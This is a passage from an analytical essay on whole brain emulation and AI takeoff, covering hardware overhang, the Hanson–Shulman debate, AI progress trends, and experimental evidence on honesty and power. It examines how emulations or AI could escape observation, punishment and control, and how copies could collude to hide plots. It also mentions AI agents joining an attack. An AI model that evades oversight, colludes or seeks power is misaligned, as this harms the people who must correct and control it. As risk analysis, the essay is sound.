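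A takeoff could leave people too little time even without a sudden jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes sudden jumps from progress that is continuous but fast. An emulation might start at human level, as Eth says, and still set off very rapid change.

### Ten million years of thinking in one

Eth's argument implies a limit on how clever the first emulation would be, but not on how many copies her owners could run. The number of copies depends on the hardware overhang, the computing power already in place when she first works. *Superintelligence 27* adds that a large overhang would give a better chance to small projects, which might care less about safety.

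Suppose a laboratory can run 10,000 copies of an emulated engineer at 1,000 times human speed. In one calendar year they do

10,000 × 1,000 = 10,000,000 person-years

of thinking. No copy is any more intelligent than the original engineer, but each has 1,000 years in which to pursue her ideas.

They would achieve less than that number suggests, because a project also has to wait for experiments, deliveries and other people. If a share *f* of its time must pass at ordinary speed, thinking 1,000 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of

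1 / (f + (1 − f)/1,000).

If *f* is 10%, the project goes only about ten times faster, and if *f* is 1%, it goes about 91 times faster. Adding researchers has limits too. *Researcher Returns Diminish* points out that economists expect each additional researcher to contribute less, and that young copies of a prolific researcher might not repeat her success in other fields.

A thousandfold speed also looks out of reach on today's chips. By the estimates in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the sceptical memo from 2026, an emulation's chips must all finish a step and exchange results for every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds per step, and the calculation takes about 11. At ten times, they have only 10 microseconds, less than the calculation alone takes. At 1,000 times, they would have a tenth of a microsecond, in which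 light travels about 30 metres. *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about an economy of emulations, imagines workers at that speed, but on hardware specialised for emulation.

The world's AI chips could run about 2,000 emulations at the end of 2026. At five times human speed, those emulations would do 10,000 person-years of thinking a year, a thousandth of the amount in the example.

### Why a late arrival could be sudden

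The overhang could be much larger by the time anyone builds an emulation. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) sets out an argument that Sandberg and Shulman had made about machine intelligence in general. If computing power is the last thing researchers lack, the first human-level machine will use almost all they can afford, and they can add copies only as they acquire more hardware. If the last thing they lack is an idea, computers keep improving while they search for it, and they can run many copies at once when they find it. Eckersley and Sandberg's view that emulation would be safer with slower processors rests on similar reasoning.

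Sandberg hoped that hardware would be the limiting factor for emulation, so that better scanning could bring it about early and gradually. But he warned that researchers might get stuck on the neuroscience, and that "hardware overhang applies to brain emulations too". His warning fits the situation in 2026 better. The world probably has enough chips for the first emulations, but nobody has scanned a whole human brain in the necessary detail or worked out how its neurons change as a person learns.

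A rough projection shows how the overhang might grow. The memo uses a forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2027. Suppose the total then grows by 25% a year, the rate that AI Impacts' *What if you turned the world’s hardware into AI minds?* assumes for computing hardware in general. By 2047, close to Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, there would be enough for

100,000,000 × 1.25²⁰ / 20,000 ≈ 430,000 emulations.

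At five times human speed, the emulations would do more than two million person-years of thinking a year. Better software could raise that number. The memo estimates that an emulation needs several hundred times as much computation as one researcher thinks the brain's cognitive work requires. Closing that gap would allow far more copies to run, but only if each copy also needed less memory.

Bostrom's suggestion that emulations would have less spare hardware to exploit than AI built from scratch looks right, because a current language model needs less than a thousandth as many chips as an emulation. That would not be very reassuring, though, if emulations arrived late but still before human-level AI built from scratch.

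### Hanson and Shulman on the first emulations

In November 2008, Hanson and Shulman disagreed about what would follow the first working emulation. Their posts and the argument underneath them appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson, an economist, predicts that dozens of groups will try to build an emulation once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. He doubts that the first group to succeed would be much more than a year ahead, because there are few plausible ways to emulate a brain and news of a success would attract enormous investment. He expects that group to quickly cut the cost of its emulation by several orders of magnitude, but further savings would soon become hard to find. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept the product.

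Hanson expects the world economy to speed up dramatically, with emulations and their owners soon dominating it. But he thinks the gains would come from thousands of small improvements, and knowledge of them would leak. A leading country might become as dominant as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, without taking over the world.

Shulman's reply, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, concentrates on what the emulations would work on. Once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer's salary, the project can put copies of her to work on improving emulation. It no longer has to recruit and train people, so its progress depends mainly on how many computers it has. Shulman describes this as

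ds/dt = h × e(s),

where *s* is the research done so far, in researcher-years, *h* is the available hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Research improves the software, which raises *e*, which speeds up research.

Shulman doesn't give a formula for *e*, but a simple one illustrates the disagreement. If *e* is proportional to *s* raised to the power *p*, each doubling of *s* takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the previous one. If *p* is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, so progress slows. If *p* is 1.5, each takes 29% less time, and an unlimited number of doublings would fit into about 3.4 times the length of the first. Some physical limit would stop this, but probably after enormous change. Hanson expects easy savings to run out, which corresponds to a low *p*.

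Shulman argues that a large hardware base would turn steady improvement into an explosion. But in his equation, more hardware makes everything happen proportionally faster without changing whether progress accelerates or slows down over time. The speedup could still be alarming, because with 1,000 times as much hardware, software improvements that would have taken 20 years would take about a week if none of them had to wait for a physical experiment.

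Yudkowsky saw a problem with relying on the brain's tangled structure to prevent a fast takeoff. He argued that a method able to make emulations a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane would also be powerful enough to upgrade them. Hanson replied that the efficiency would come from simplifying an initial model that was probably more detailed than necessary. If he is right, emulations could come to need much less computing power while staying no smarter than people. But needing less computing power would mean more copies, so the tangled structure would still not prevent a fast takeoff.

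### Who would end up in control

Shulman expected power to become far more concentrated than Hanson did. He thought any government that understood the technology would seize it from a private company. The government could scan a few loyal experts and keep their copies loyal with the kind of testing and resetting he later proposed for superorganisms. With much of the country's computing power, these emulations could monitor the population, run military robots and improve themselves. Shulman imagined that one project would end up controlling the world.

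Hanson thought profit-seeking companies would choose people who stayed sane as emulations and could earn high wages, and that such people were unlikely to be fanatically loyal. He pointed out that twins fight and ideological movements split.

He also denied that owning emulations would give the leader a growing advantage. If the leader used an emulation for its own research, it would lose the rent another firm would have paid for her, so she would cost the leader as much as she would cost any other firm. Shulman replied that the leader would not rent out its emulations if doing so might let others copy the technology. While it kept the secret, it could get far more research for its money than its rivals could. James Miller, another contributor to the debate, objected that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman answered that lenders might doubt they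 could make a borrower repay them once it had become more powerful than the courts.

Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about the risk of war. Hanson expected countries to adopt emulation because, like most new technologies, it would lower costs. He compared Shulman's comments to "crazy paranoid rants" and warned that people who expect total war help to bring it about. Shulman argued that powerful groups restrain themselves partly because they can gain from trading with weaker groups or taxing them, and that this restraint would largely disappear if emulations worked for less than it costs to keep a person alive. He did not think war was inevitable, and he wanted treaties backed by inspections. Miller shared Shulman's worry and feared that the United States and China might each take large risks to finish first, even though both would prefer to go slowly.

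The memo's figures weaken Shulman's account of the first months. He assumed that a government could immediately run many millions of copies, but a government with a quarter of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 500. At $40,000 an hour for each emulation, hiring people would also still make sense. The feedback Shulman describes would begin only after costs had fallen a long way. His account of concentrated power is harder to dismiss, because 500 loyal copies of a capable official could be useful to a dictator even at that price.

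Hanson's post assumes that no other form of machine intelligence exists. *The Age of Em* similarly assumes that AI built from scratch will be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive. On current evidence, emulations are unlikely to arrive before AI passes that point. If AI systems can already do most research by then, adding a few thousand slow and expensive emulations would hardly change the pace of progress.

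### Picking the lock

Emulation could also arrive abruptly. Katja Grace, who studies technological progress, observes in *Discontinuous paths* that most technologies improve fairly smoothly. She thinks emulation might be an exception, because its makers would in effect steal a technology instead of designing it. As an analogy, she imagines an advanced civilisation's nanotechnology locked away nearby. People could improve their lock-picking tools for years without gaining any nanotechnology, then get all of it when the lock opened.

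A model that reproduces nearly everything a brain does might be of little use if the missing part is what lets the brain learn or think coherently. Fixing that part could turn a useless emulation into one that can do a competent engineer's work. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes a debate in which Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that emulations would have a sharp threshold of this kind.

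In the 2008 debate, Miller suggested how such a threshold might still give some warning. A rich group could rent enough computing power to run one emulation for a thousand hours, perhaps at a tenth of human speed, just to be first. Everyone would know years in advance that cheaper ones were coming. This was a reasonable expectation when hardware looked like the main obstacle. But by the memo's estimates, a thousand hours would cost only about $40 million today, so hardware would do little to delay later emulations.

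The effect of emulations arriving abruptly depends on what they replace. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers the argument that copying the first human-level machine would suddenly add a vast amount of intelligence to the world. It argues that easy copying seldom causes a jump, because the new product usually replaces one that is almost as good. When a better music player spreads to millions of computers, for example, it replaces the music players they already had. Emulations that came before human-level AI would have no such predecessor and could cause a real jump, while those that came afterwards would mostly compete with software that could already do their jobs.

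Grace's argument is a problem for proponents because it relies on the same all-or-nothing quality that they cite as a reason to trust an emulation's motives. If a model does no useful work until it is nearly perfect, the first useful emulation will probably have human motives but arrive with little warning. If rough models can do useful work, as seems likely for closely supervised jobs, emulations will arrive more gradually, but those rough models may lack the original person's conscience. Getting both a gradual arrival and reliable motives would take some luck.

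### How quickly other AI has improved

The case for a slower takeoff also depends on how fast a takeoff would be with AI built from scratch. Eth feared that such AI might be far more capable than people from the start. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expected a fast or medium takeoff because a machine would eventually do most of the work of improving itself. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next.

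So far, AI has approached and passed human performance in many steps. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The table combines Epoch's published scores with METR's estimates.

| Model | Date | Epoch's index | METR's time horizon |
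|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | About 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | – | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen roughly 15 points a year, with no sign of a sudden leap. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and lately it has doubled about every three to four months. This progress is very fast, but people could watch it happen, and they found failures such as the Hugging Face attack while the systems were still far from all-powerful.

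METR's tests contain too few long tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, so a leap beyond that point might not show up. A correction in March 2026 also lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. An average can also hide large differences between skills. AI Impacts describes the argument that a machine must be adequate at everything before it can replace a person, by which time it may be far better than people at some things. The organisation doubts that this often causes a large jump, since people can usually work alongside a machine before it replaces them.

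### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

A fast takeoff of the kind Bostrom describes would need AI to do much of the work of improving AI, and it has begun to do some of it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted that May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work.

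Independent evidence is less striking. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. OpenAI says it has built an automated research intern, but Help Net Security reports that the system needed human help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

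Epoch's index gives a rough check on these claims. Claude went from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it in a little over a year, and the best score on the index rose at a fairly steady rate over roughly the same period. So automating the coding hasn't obviously sped up progress so far. We can't tell from the index whether it had no effect or offset a slowdown, which might have happened because easy improvements were running out.

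The steady trend is weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most of the research. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* accepts that METR's curve looks gradual but compares AI to nuclear fission. If each neutron in a reactor leads on average to 0.99 more, a thousand neutrons will have almost died out after a thousand generations. If each leads to 1.01, there will be about 21 million. Moving a control rod very slightly could switch the reactor from one case to the other. In the equation for emulated researchers, *p* has a similar threshold at 1, and a record of research done mostly by people is little evidence of what *p* would be once machines do most of it.

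AI Impacts argues against assuming the worst, since feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world. It has confirmed only about five cases in which a technology gained more than ten years' worth of its usual progress in one step. Those cases provide a useful starting estimate, but few past technologies could do research on their own successors.

This evidence reduces the advantage Eth claimed for emulations, because the AI developers have built came with years of warning. That AI might still take off quickly later, but so might emulations once they were cheaper and doing the research.

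The overhang would be especially important under the memo's hypothetical moratorium on advanced AI, because huge data centres would have less AI to run. The chips forecast for the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations, and better software could multiply that number without any new chips. Governments that wanted emulations to arrive gradually would have to control the use of those chips as well as the development of AI.

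## How far good conduct depends on constraints that emulations could escape

A person who cheats her neighbours knows she may lose her friends, her job or her freedom. An emulation with many copies of herself and control of her own computers might not have to worry about any of those losses. A sceptic can therefore accept that an accurate emulation would have the same motives as the person she was copied from and still doubt that she would behave as well. Most of the evidence about human conduct comes from people living among equals who could watch them, punish them, refuse to work with them and outlive them.

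An inequality makes the objection more precise. Suppose that someone does wrong when

g > c + qF,

where *g* is what she would gain, *c* is what the act would cost her in conscience, *q* is the chance that others will catch her, and *F* is what she would suffer if they did. Forty years of good conduct show that the right-hand side was usually large enough, but not how much of it was conscience. If conscience was most of it, an emulation beyond anyone's control would behave much as her template had. If fear of punishment was most of it, her good conduct could end on the first day that nobody could punish her.

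### What restrains people now

The table lists the main outside constraints on people and the features of emulation that could weaken them.

| Constraint | How it works on people | How an emulation could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Colleagues, neighbours and auditors may notice wrongdoing | Speed: at 1,000 times human speed, one night would give her eleven months to act |
| Punishment | Courts and victims can make a wrongdoer suffer | Backups: another copy survives, and a court may be unable to tell which copy was guilty |
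| Refusal | Soldiers, staff and customers can stop cooperating | Copying: her own copies can do the work |
| Rough equality | A few people acting together can usually overpower anyone | Copying and speed: she could outnumber or outpace her opponents |
| Death | Every ruler dies, and someone else takes over | Backups: she could stay in power indefinitely |

Soldiers' refusal to obey orders has sometimes decided who governs a country. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but troops would not storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. A ruler whose soldiers were all copies of one loyal emulation would have much less reason to fear such a refusal. A government that depends on taxes also has some reason to keep its people healthy and employed, and it would lose that reason if copies did all the work.

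The first emulations would not be in this position. Even at the sceptical memo's upper limit of five times human speed, an early emulation would experience only a working week in a night. Whoever owned her chips could switch her off. She would be under tighter control than almost any living person, and her owner would be the one who escaped the usual constraints. The objection applies to later emulations, once they are cheap and fast, or to any emulation that gains control of the hardware she runs on.

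### Honesty when nobody can check

Researchers can get some idea of how strong conscience is by giving people a chance to lie without being caught. In *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, Gächter and Schulz asked 2,568 students in 23 countries to roll a die in a cup, where no one else could see it, and report the number. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many units of money, and a 6 earned nothing. Honest students would have claimed 2.5 units on average, and students who cared only about money would have claimed 5.

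The average across countries was 3.32. About 8% of students reported the worthless six, roughly half as many as chance would produce, which implies that about 49% were completely honest. About 16% seem to have lied to get the maximum. Many of the others probably bent the rules. The instructions were to roll twice but report only the first roll, and a student who reported the better of the two would claim, on average,

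(0×1 + 1×3 + 2×5 + 3×7 + 4×9 + 5×11) / 36 ≈ 3.47 units.

In 13 of the 23 countries, the pattern of claims was statistically indistinguishable from this one. Many people apparently have enough conscience to avoid an outright lie, but will take an advantage if they can still think of themselves as honest.

Outside constraints may also help form a conscience. Students from countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud claimed an average of 3.53 units, compared with 3.17 in the other countries. Claims also tended to be lower in countries with stronger limits on the executive, even when Gächter and Schulz used the limits that existed in the 1890s. They think institutions and values probably influence each other. If so, an emulation would keep the honesty she had learned, but a society of emulations without such institutions might gradually lose it. The share of students who lied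 for the maximum was not clearly related to corruption, so weak institutions may encourage rule-bending more than flagrant cheating.

The most encouraging evidence is an experiment with lost wallets, reported by Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues in *Civic honesty around the globe*. Research assistants handed 17,303 wallets to staff at banks, hotels, police stations and other institutions in 40 countries, said they had found them in the street, and left without giving their names. Each wallet was transparent and contained the supposed owner's email address. Staff contacted the owner about 40% of the time if the wallet held no money and 51% if it held the equivalent of $13.45. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15, and the rate rose to 72%.

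Fewer people kept the wallet when it held more money, even though they had more to gain. In surveys, people said that failing to return a fuller wallet would feel more like stealing. In terms of the inequality, *c* rose faster than *g*. Concern for the owner also mattered, since people were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet that also contained a key. Security cameras and bystanders did not explain the effect of the money. The 279 leading economists surveyed failed to predict this effect, and members of the public expected the opposite, so people may underestimate one another's consciences.

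This is evidence that many people behave well when they could probably get away with behaving badly. But the staff were at work, and a stranger had just seen them accept the wallet. Even when the wallets held some money, staff did not report nearly half of them. Average reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% between countries, so where an emulation's template grew up would matter a great deal.

The results of dictator game experiments are less flattering. In 2011 Christoph Engel combined many of them and found that people gave the other player about 28% of the money on average, and more than a third gave nothing. In some earlier experiments, giving fell by about half when even the experimenters could not tell who had given what.

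Zhang and Ortmann repeated Engel's analysis in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* and, contrary to Engel, found that people give significantly less if the rules also let them take money from the other player. Some of the apparent generosity in the ordinary game may therefore be a response to the available choices, and someone with power over others usually has the option of taking.

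### Power over other people's pay

Experiments that give people real power over others come closer to the sceptics' worry. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues randomly assigned 162 Swiss business students to be leaders and let each decide how to pay one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points to give the follower 20 more, or gain 50 points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and reduced their followers' total by 180.

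The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose to profit at the followers' expense.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In a second experiment, the researchers first asked 270 students what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% said that a leader should profit at a follower's expense, and the researchers told everyone this result. The leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages. Partway through, some of them received two more followers and later the very profitable fourth option. Among leaders who had said beforehand that profiting this way was wrong, 47% of those with little power never did it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with more power.

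Leaders who scored high on honesty in personality tests made fewer selfish choices at the start, but honesty did not protect them from becoming more selfish as their power grew. This counts against relying on such tests to choose honest templates. The effect of power was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. An emulation's makers would have to choose its hormone levels, so they might be able to reduce this risk. However, the researchers only measured the leaders' natural levels, so their results do not show that changing those levels would help.

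Bendahan and colleagues explain these results by supposing that power weakens conscience. In their model, a leader who takes an amount *x* has a utility of

L + lx − c(p) × max(x − n, 0),

where *L* is her starting pay, *l* is her gain from each unit she takes, *n* is the most that social norms allow her to take, and *c*(*p*) is the psychological cost of each unit beyond that. If *c*(*p*) is greater than *l*, she stops at the norm. If it is smaller, she takes as much as she can. The model assumes that *c*(*p*) falls as her power, *p*, rises.

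The experimental results can be explained without that assumption. Suppose a leader's conscience stops her from breaking a norm unless she gains more than 100 points. She will refuse to break it for 50 points but will do so for 150, although her conscience has not changed. In the second experiment, the chance that a powerful leader profiteered in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when she gained followers, and then to 39% when she gained the more profitable option. A larger temptation could explain much of this increase.

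The effect of extra followers has another possible explanation. The researchers kept the followers' total loss the same, so when a leader with three followers took 50 points, each follower lost 20 instead of 60. Some leaders may have minded less because they were doing less harm to each person. That would still be worrying in a powerful emulation, who could take a little from each of a billion people.

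If power only tempts people, without changing their character, an emulation who gave up her power would be as trustworthy as she was before she had it. But if power corrupts people, her makers could not safely give it to her even for an emergency, because having it would change her and she might not give it back.

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues used the same set-up with 177 leaders. Having more options made leaders choose more selfishly, and having more followers made their reasoning about moral dilemmas less principled. The second result is some evidence that power affects how people think, even about matters unrelated to the game.

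Other research on power has held up less well. Many psychologists have tried to make people feel powerful, for instance by asking them to remember a time when they controlled someone else. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports that two such methods changed neither people's sense of power nor their concern for their reputation. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found that a temporary feeling of power had no significant overall effect on how helpful they were, though the effect varied with how visible the behaviour was to others.

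A well-known 2012 study also linked high social status with selfish behaviour, partly by watching drivers of expensive cars. *Social status and unethical behavior* (2023) repeated its field studies with larger samples and found no such link. These failed replications cast doubt on the idea that feeling important makes people behave worse. They are less relevant to experiments in which leaders actually controlled other people's money.

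Leaders in the second Swiss experiment earned an average of $59. No one knows how to extrapolate from that to control of a country, or even whether higher stakes would make people behave better or worse, because the wallet experiments found more honesty when more money was involved. But keeping a wallet feels like theft, whereas the leaders were choosing from a list of permitted options. This difference is not reassuring about absolute power, because a ruler can usually legalize whatever she wants to do, which puts her in a position more like the leaders'.

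### Rulers, and who becomes one

The political scientist Barbara Harff compared 126 civil wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997. Of these, 35 led to genocide or political mass murder. Such killing was about three and a half times as likely under autocratic governments as under democratic ones. All these countries were already in crisis, so the difference is not simply due to democracies having fewer crises.

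Comparing autocracies with democracies still doesn't isolate the effect of constraints, because the two also differ in wealth, ideology and the kinds of conflict they face, and some autocracies came to power through violence. But we would expect a large difference between them if courts, elections and a free press restrain people who would otherwise do terrible things. Even autocrats have needed thousands of people to carry out their orders, so history may understate how much harm a ruler with an army of copies could do.

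It may also overstate how badly an ordinary person would rule. As Bendahan and colleagues point out, corruption among the powerful could arise because power corrupts or because corrupt people seek power. Suppose that one person in 100 would rule monstrously, and that such people are ten times as likely as others to reach absolute power. Their share of absolute rulers would then be

(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99) ≈ 9%,

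even if power never changed anyone. A nurse whom a project had picked for her kindness, and who had never wanted to rule anybody, would be a very different case from Stalin.

A careful project could therefore look for templates among people who had not volunteered, and ask for their consent afterwards. That would reduce the selection problem at the start but would not prevent later selection, because emulations who wanted more copies and computing power would try harder to get them. After some years, the most powerful emulations might be the most ambitious ones, even if the average template had been modest. The owners of the hardware would not be a random sample of humanity either.

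In the Swiss experiments, researchers appointed leaders at random, so selection can't explain the results. The results suggest that a fair number of ordinary students will abuse a little power, but they don't show how many would abuse a great deal of it, or how badly.

### Whether emulations could check one another

Emulations could still face outside constraints when biological people can no longer enforce them, because emulations could watch, punish and refuse to help one another. A biological inspector could not keep up with an emulated banker running at 1,000 times human speed, but an emulated inspector running at the same speed could.

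Backups would even strengthen some checks. An auditor who visits the same firm for years may make friends there or start hoping for a job. An employer could restart an emulated auditor from the same saved state for each audit, so that she never got to know the firm's managers. They would have to corrupt her within a single audit, and a second copy could repeat her work.

How well emulations could restrain one another depends on who they are. A single emulation would have no equals to restrain her. This would matter little while she depended on her makers for hardware, since they could restrain her. If she escaped their control, only her conscience would restrain her. At the 2019 workshop that Wiley summarises, Koene described the danger as a lone bad actor who might become "a hegemonic god, of sorts" after uploading. That could happen only if she could also copy herself or control a great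 many machines.

A group of copies of one person would have the numbers but little of the independence. Suppose that an emulated official needs ten colleagues to keep quiet about a plot, and that 70% of people would keep quiet. If the ten are different people who decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%.

If all ten are copies of one randomly chosen person and decide alike, there is a 70% chance that none of them would report the plot; otherwise, all ten would. A group of copies would therefore have the power of many people while being about as trustworthy as one person.

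In practice, copies would act somewhat independently, because they would have different experiences and might face different versions of the choice. Copies of one language model don't always act alike either. Some agents refused to join the Hugging Face attack, though that did not stop the others. And copies who remembered the same childhood and trusted one another completely might be better than strangers at keeping a secret.

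A varied population of emulations would come closest to human society. Emulations with different owners, professions and nationalities could recreate most of the constraints in the table, including the risk that subordinates would refuse to obey. Using templates from several countries would be a sensible precaution, because honesty varied a lot between countries in the wallet and dice experiments.

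Variety among emulations would help little if any of them could copy herself freely. One emulation among 1,000 who doubled her numbers every day would outnumber all the others in ten days, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. By the memo's figures, those copies would need about 20 million chips, or half the world's supply at the end of 2026, so for now she would have to steal the hardware. If emulations became much cheaper, they would need limits on copying as much as we need limits on private armies.

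Even a well-balanced population could treat some people badly. At the same workshop, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, asked whether a small group of wise overseers or the public should control AI. He preferred the public and complained that the corporate and military leaders who currently control AI were not chosen for their wisdom. Wiley was doubtful, because crowds can turn into mobs and majorities can oppress minorities. Emulations who checked one another might prevent any one of them from becoming a tyrant but still agree to exploit a group that none of them belonged to. That group might be biological people, if emulations were more loyal to one another than to them.

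### Compared with a machine that has no conscience

AI built from scratch could escape the same constraints. It is easier to copy than an emulation, already runs faster than people at many tasks, and can survive as a backup. If outside constraints fail, *qF* falls towards zero for both kinds of mind, and the inequality becomes

g > c.

A machine with no conscience has a *c* of zero and would do anything that served its goals, so even a weak conscience would be an improvement. About half of the students in the dice experiment were completely honest when lying was safe, whereas a machine that cared only about money would have claimed 5 every time.

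The sceptic's best reply concerns *g*. Human rulers may want things that a machine might not, such as admiration, revenge or the humiliation of an enemy, and some of the worst things rulers have done served no practical purpose. But a machine with a large enough goal of any kind would have reason to seek power, as Salamon feared, and indifference to human life would do little to protect people in its way.

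Present-day AI does not fit this picture of a machine without a conscience well. Language models behave in at least some of the ways that conscience leads people to behave, and developers can train them to be deferential. If that training held when a system had the chance to take control, the system could be safer in a position of great power than an accurate copy of a decent person. But developers would have to show that it held, and the incidents of 2026 happened when models had far less power than that.

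The human evidence supports emulations better in jobs with ordinary amounts of power, because outside constraints would still apply and a decent template's record would still be relevant. This is a reason to keep early emulations in such jobs, with several different templates and strict limits on copying. It is a much weaker reason to give an emulation power that nobody could take back.

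## Whether emulations would side with biological humanity

Most decent people would save their own child from a fire before a stranger's, and would fight hard to stay alive. A perfect copy of such a person would have the same attachments, but some would now be directed at different things. If a nurse were emulated, for example, her wish for her own body to go on living would become a wish for a program on somebody's computers to keep running.

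Some values refer to the person who holds them, so people who share them can still be in conflict. Two doctors who both want as many patients as possible to recover want the same outcome, but if each wants the last seat in a lifeboat for herself, they are rivals. An accurate copy would keep both kinds of desire, so an emulation could share all the values of the person she was copied from and still be a rival to people with those values.

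Loyalty to a group raises the same problem. After the scan, a woman who puts her own people first might still see her old neighbours as her people, or she might come to see other emulations, or the other copies of herself, that way instead. No one could predict which from her life before the scan, because she had never had to choose between them.

### What they might fight over

The most basic conflict would be over computing power. By the sceptical memo's figures, keeping one emulation running would cost about $350 million a year. A hospital might prefer to spend the money on language models, and an emulated surgeon would have good reason to oppose that choice, since without funding it would stop running.

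An emulation could also come into conflict with biological people over her legal standing. Because scanning destroys the brain, a court might treat the person who was scanned as dead. Her daughter would then inherit a house that the emulation remembers buying. If the court instead ruled that the emulation still owned the house, it would have to decide whether a second copy owned it too.

Emulations would also want protection from deletion. Several precautions that would make them safer for humans, such as restarting a worker from the same saved state every morning, would erase their memories and perhaps, in their own view, end their lives.

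Political control may be the hardest issue to settle. If every copy had a vote, one emulation could win an election in a town of 10,000 voters by making 10,001 copies of herself the night before. If copies couldn't vote, biological people might end up governing a much larger population that had no say in its laws.

### How readily people take sides

People can become loyal to a group for almost no reason. In 1971 Henri Tajfel and colleagues reported experiments with schoolboys from Bristol. In one, they divided the boys at random but told each boy that he was in a group that preferred either Klee's paintings or Kandinsky's. Each boy then awarded points, worth small amounts of money, to two others whom he knew only by code number and group. He could not award any to himself.

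The boys favoured their own group, and would even give it fewer points to keep it ahead of the other group. On one scale, a boy could give 19 points to a member of his own group and 25 to a member of the other, or choose from a series of steps leading to 7 and 1. Wanting their group to come out ahead shifted the boys' choices towards 7 and 1.

In 2014, Daniel Balliet and colleagues combined 212 results on cooperation and found that people cooperated modestly more with members of their own group than with outsiders, by about 0.32 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, someone dealing with an insider would be more cooperative than someone dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The difference was larger, at 0.42 standard deviations, in games where each player's result depended on what the others did.

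Balliet and colleagues also found that the bias came more from extra generosity towards insiders than from hostility towards outsiders. That makes neglect a more likely danger than hatred. Neglect could still be deadly if emulations bid up the price of electricity or land until biological people could not afford it. Most of these experiments also involved small stakes, whereas emulations and biological people would have serious matters to quarrel about.

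Contact between groups usually reduces prejudice. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies in 2006 and found a correlation of about −0.21 between contact and prejudice, though part of the correlation may arise because tolerant people seek contact. Salma Mousa avoided that problem in an experiment published in 2020 by randomly assigning Christian footballers in northern Iraq to all-Christian teams or to teams with some Muslim players. Those on mixed teams were later more likely to train with Muslims and to vote to give a sportsmanship prize to a Muslim from another team. But they were not clearly more willing to mix with Muslims they didn't know outside football. Working beside a few emulations might therefore improve relations with those emulations more than with emulations in general.

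A shared identity can also change whom people help. In a 2005 study by Mark Levine and colleagues, Manchester United fans saw a runner fall and apparently hurt himself. Among fans who had just been thinking about their own team, 12 of 13 helped the runner when he wore a United shirt, and 3 of 10 helped when he wore the shirt of Liverpool, a rival club. Among those who had been thinking about football fans in general, 7 of 10 helped when he wore a Liverpool shirt, but only 2 of 9 helped when he wore a plain one. The samples were small, but the results suggest that it would matter whether an emulation thought of herself as a human being who happened to run on a computer or as a member of a new digital people.

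### Copies willing to be deleted

Competition might favour emulations that were loyal first to their own copies. Shulman argues that competition would produce "superorganisms", groups of emulations whose members accept being deleted to serve a shared aim.

Shulman first considers how firms could make emulations more productive. A programmer does her best work when she is rested and interested, so a firm could save her emulation in that state, start a fresh copy for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. A firm could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the most successful and delete the rest. It could try simulated drugs or brain surgery too, although most of those experiments would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill.

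All of this is much easier if the copies don't object, and some might not. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed her body and built an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept death for a cause, as soldiers do, if other copies could carry on their lives. Even an emulation who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to encourage loyalty among her copies. If she expects to become two copies and cares equally about both, she will want each to care about the other.

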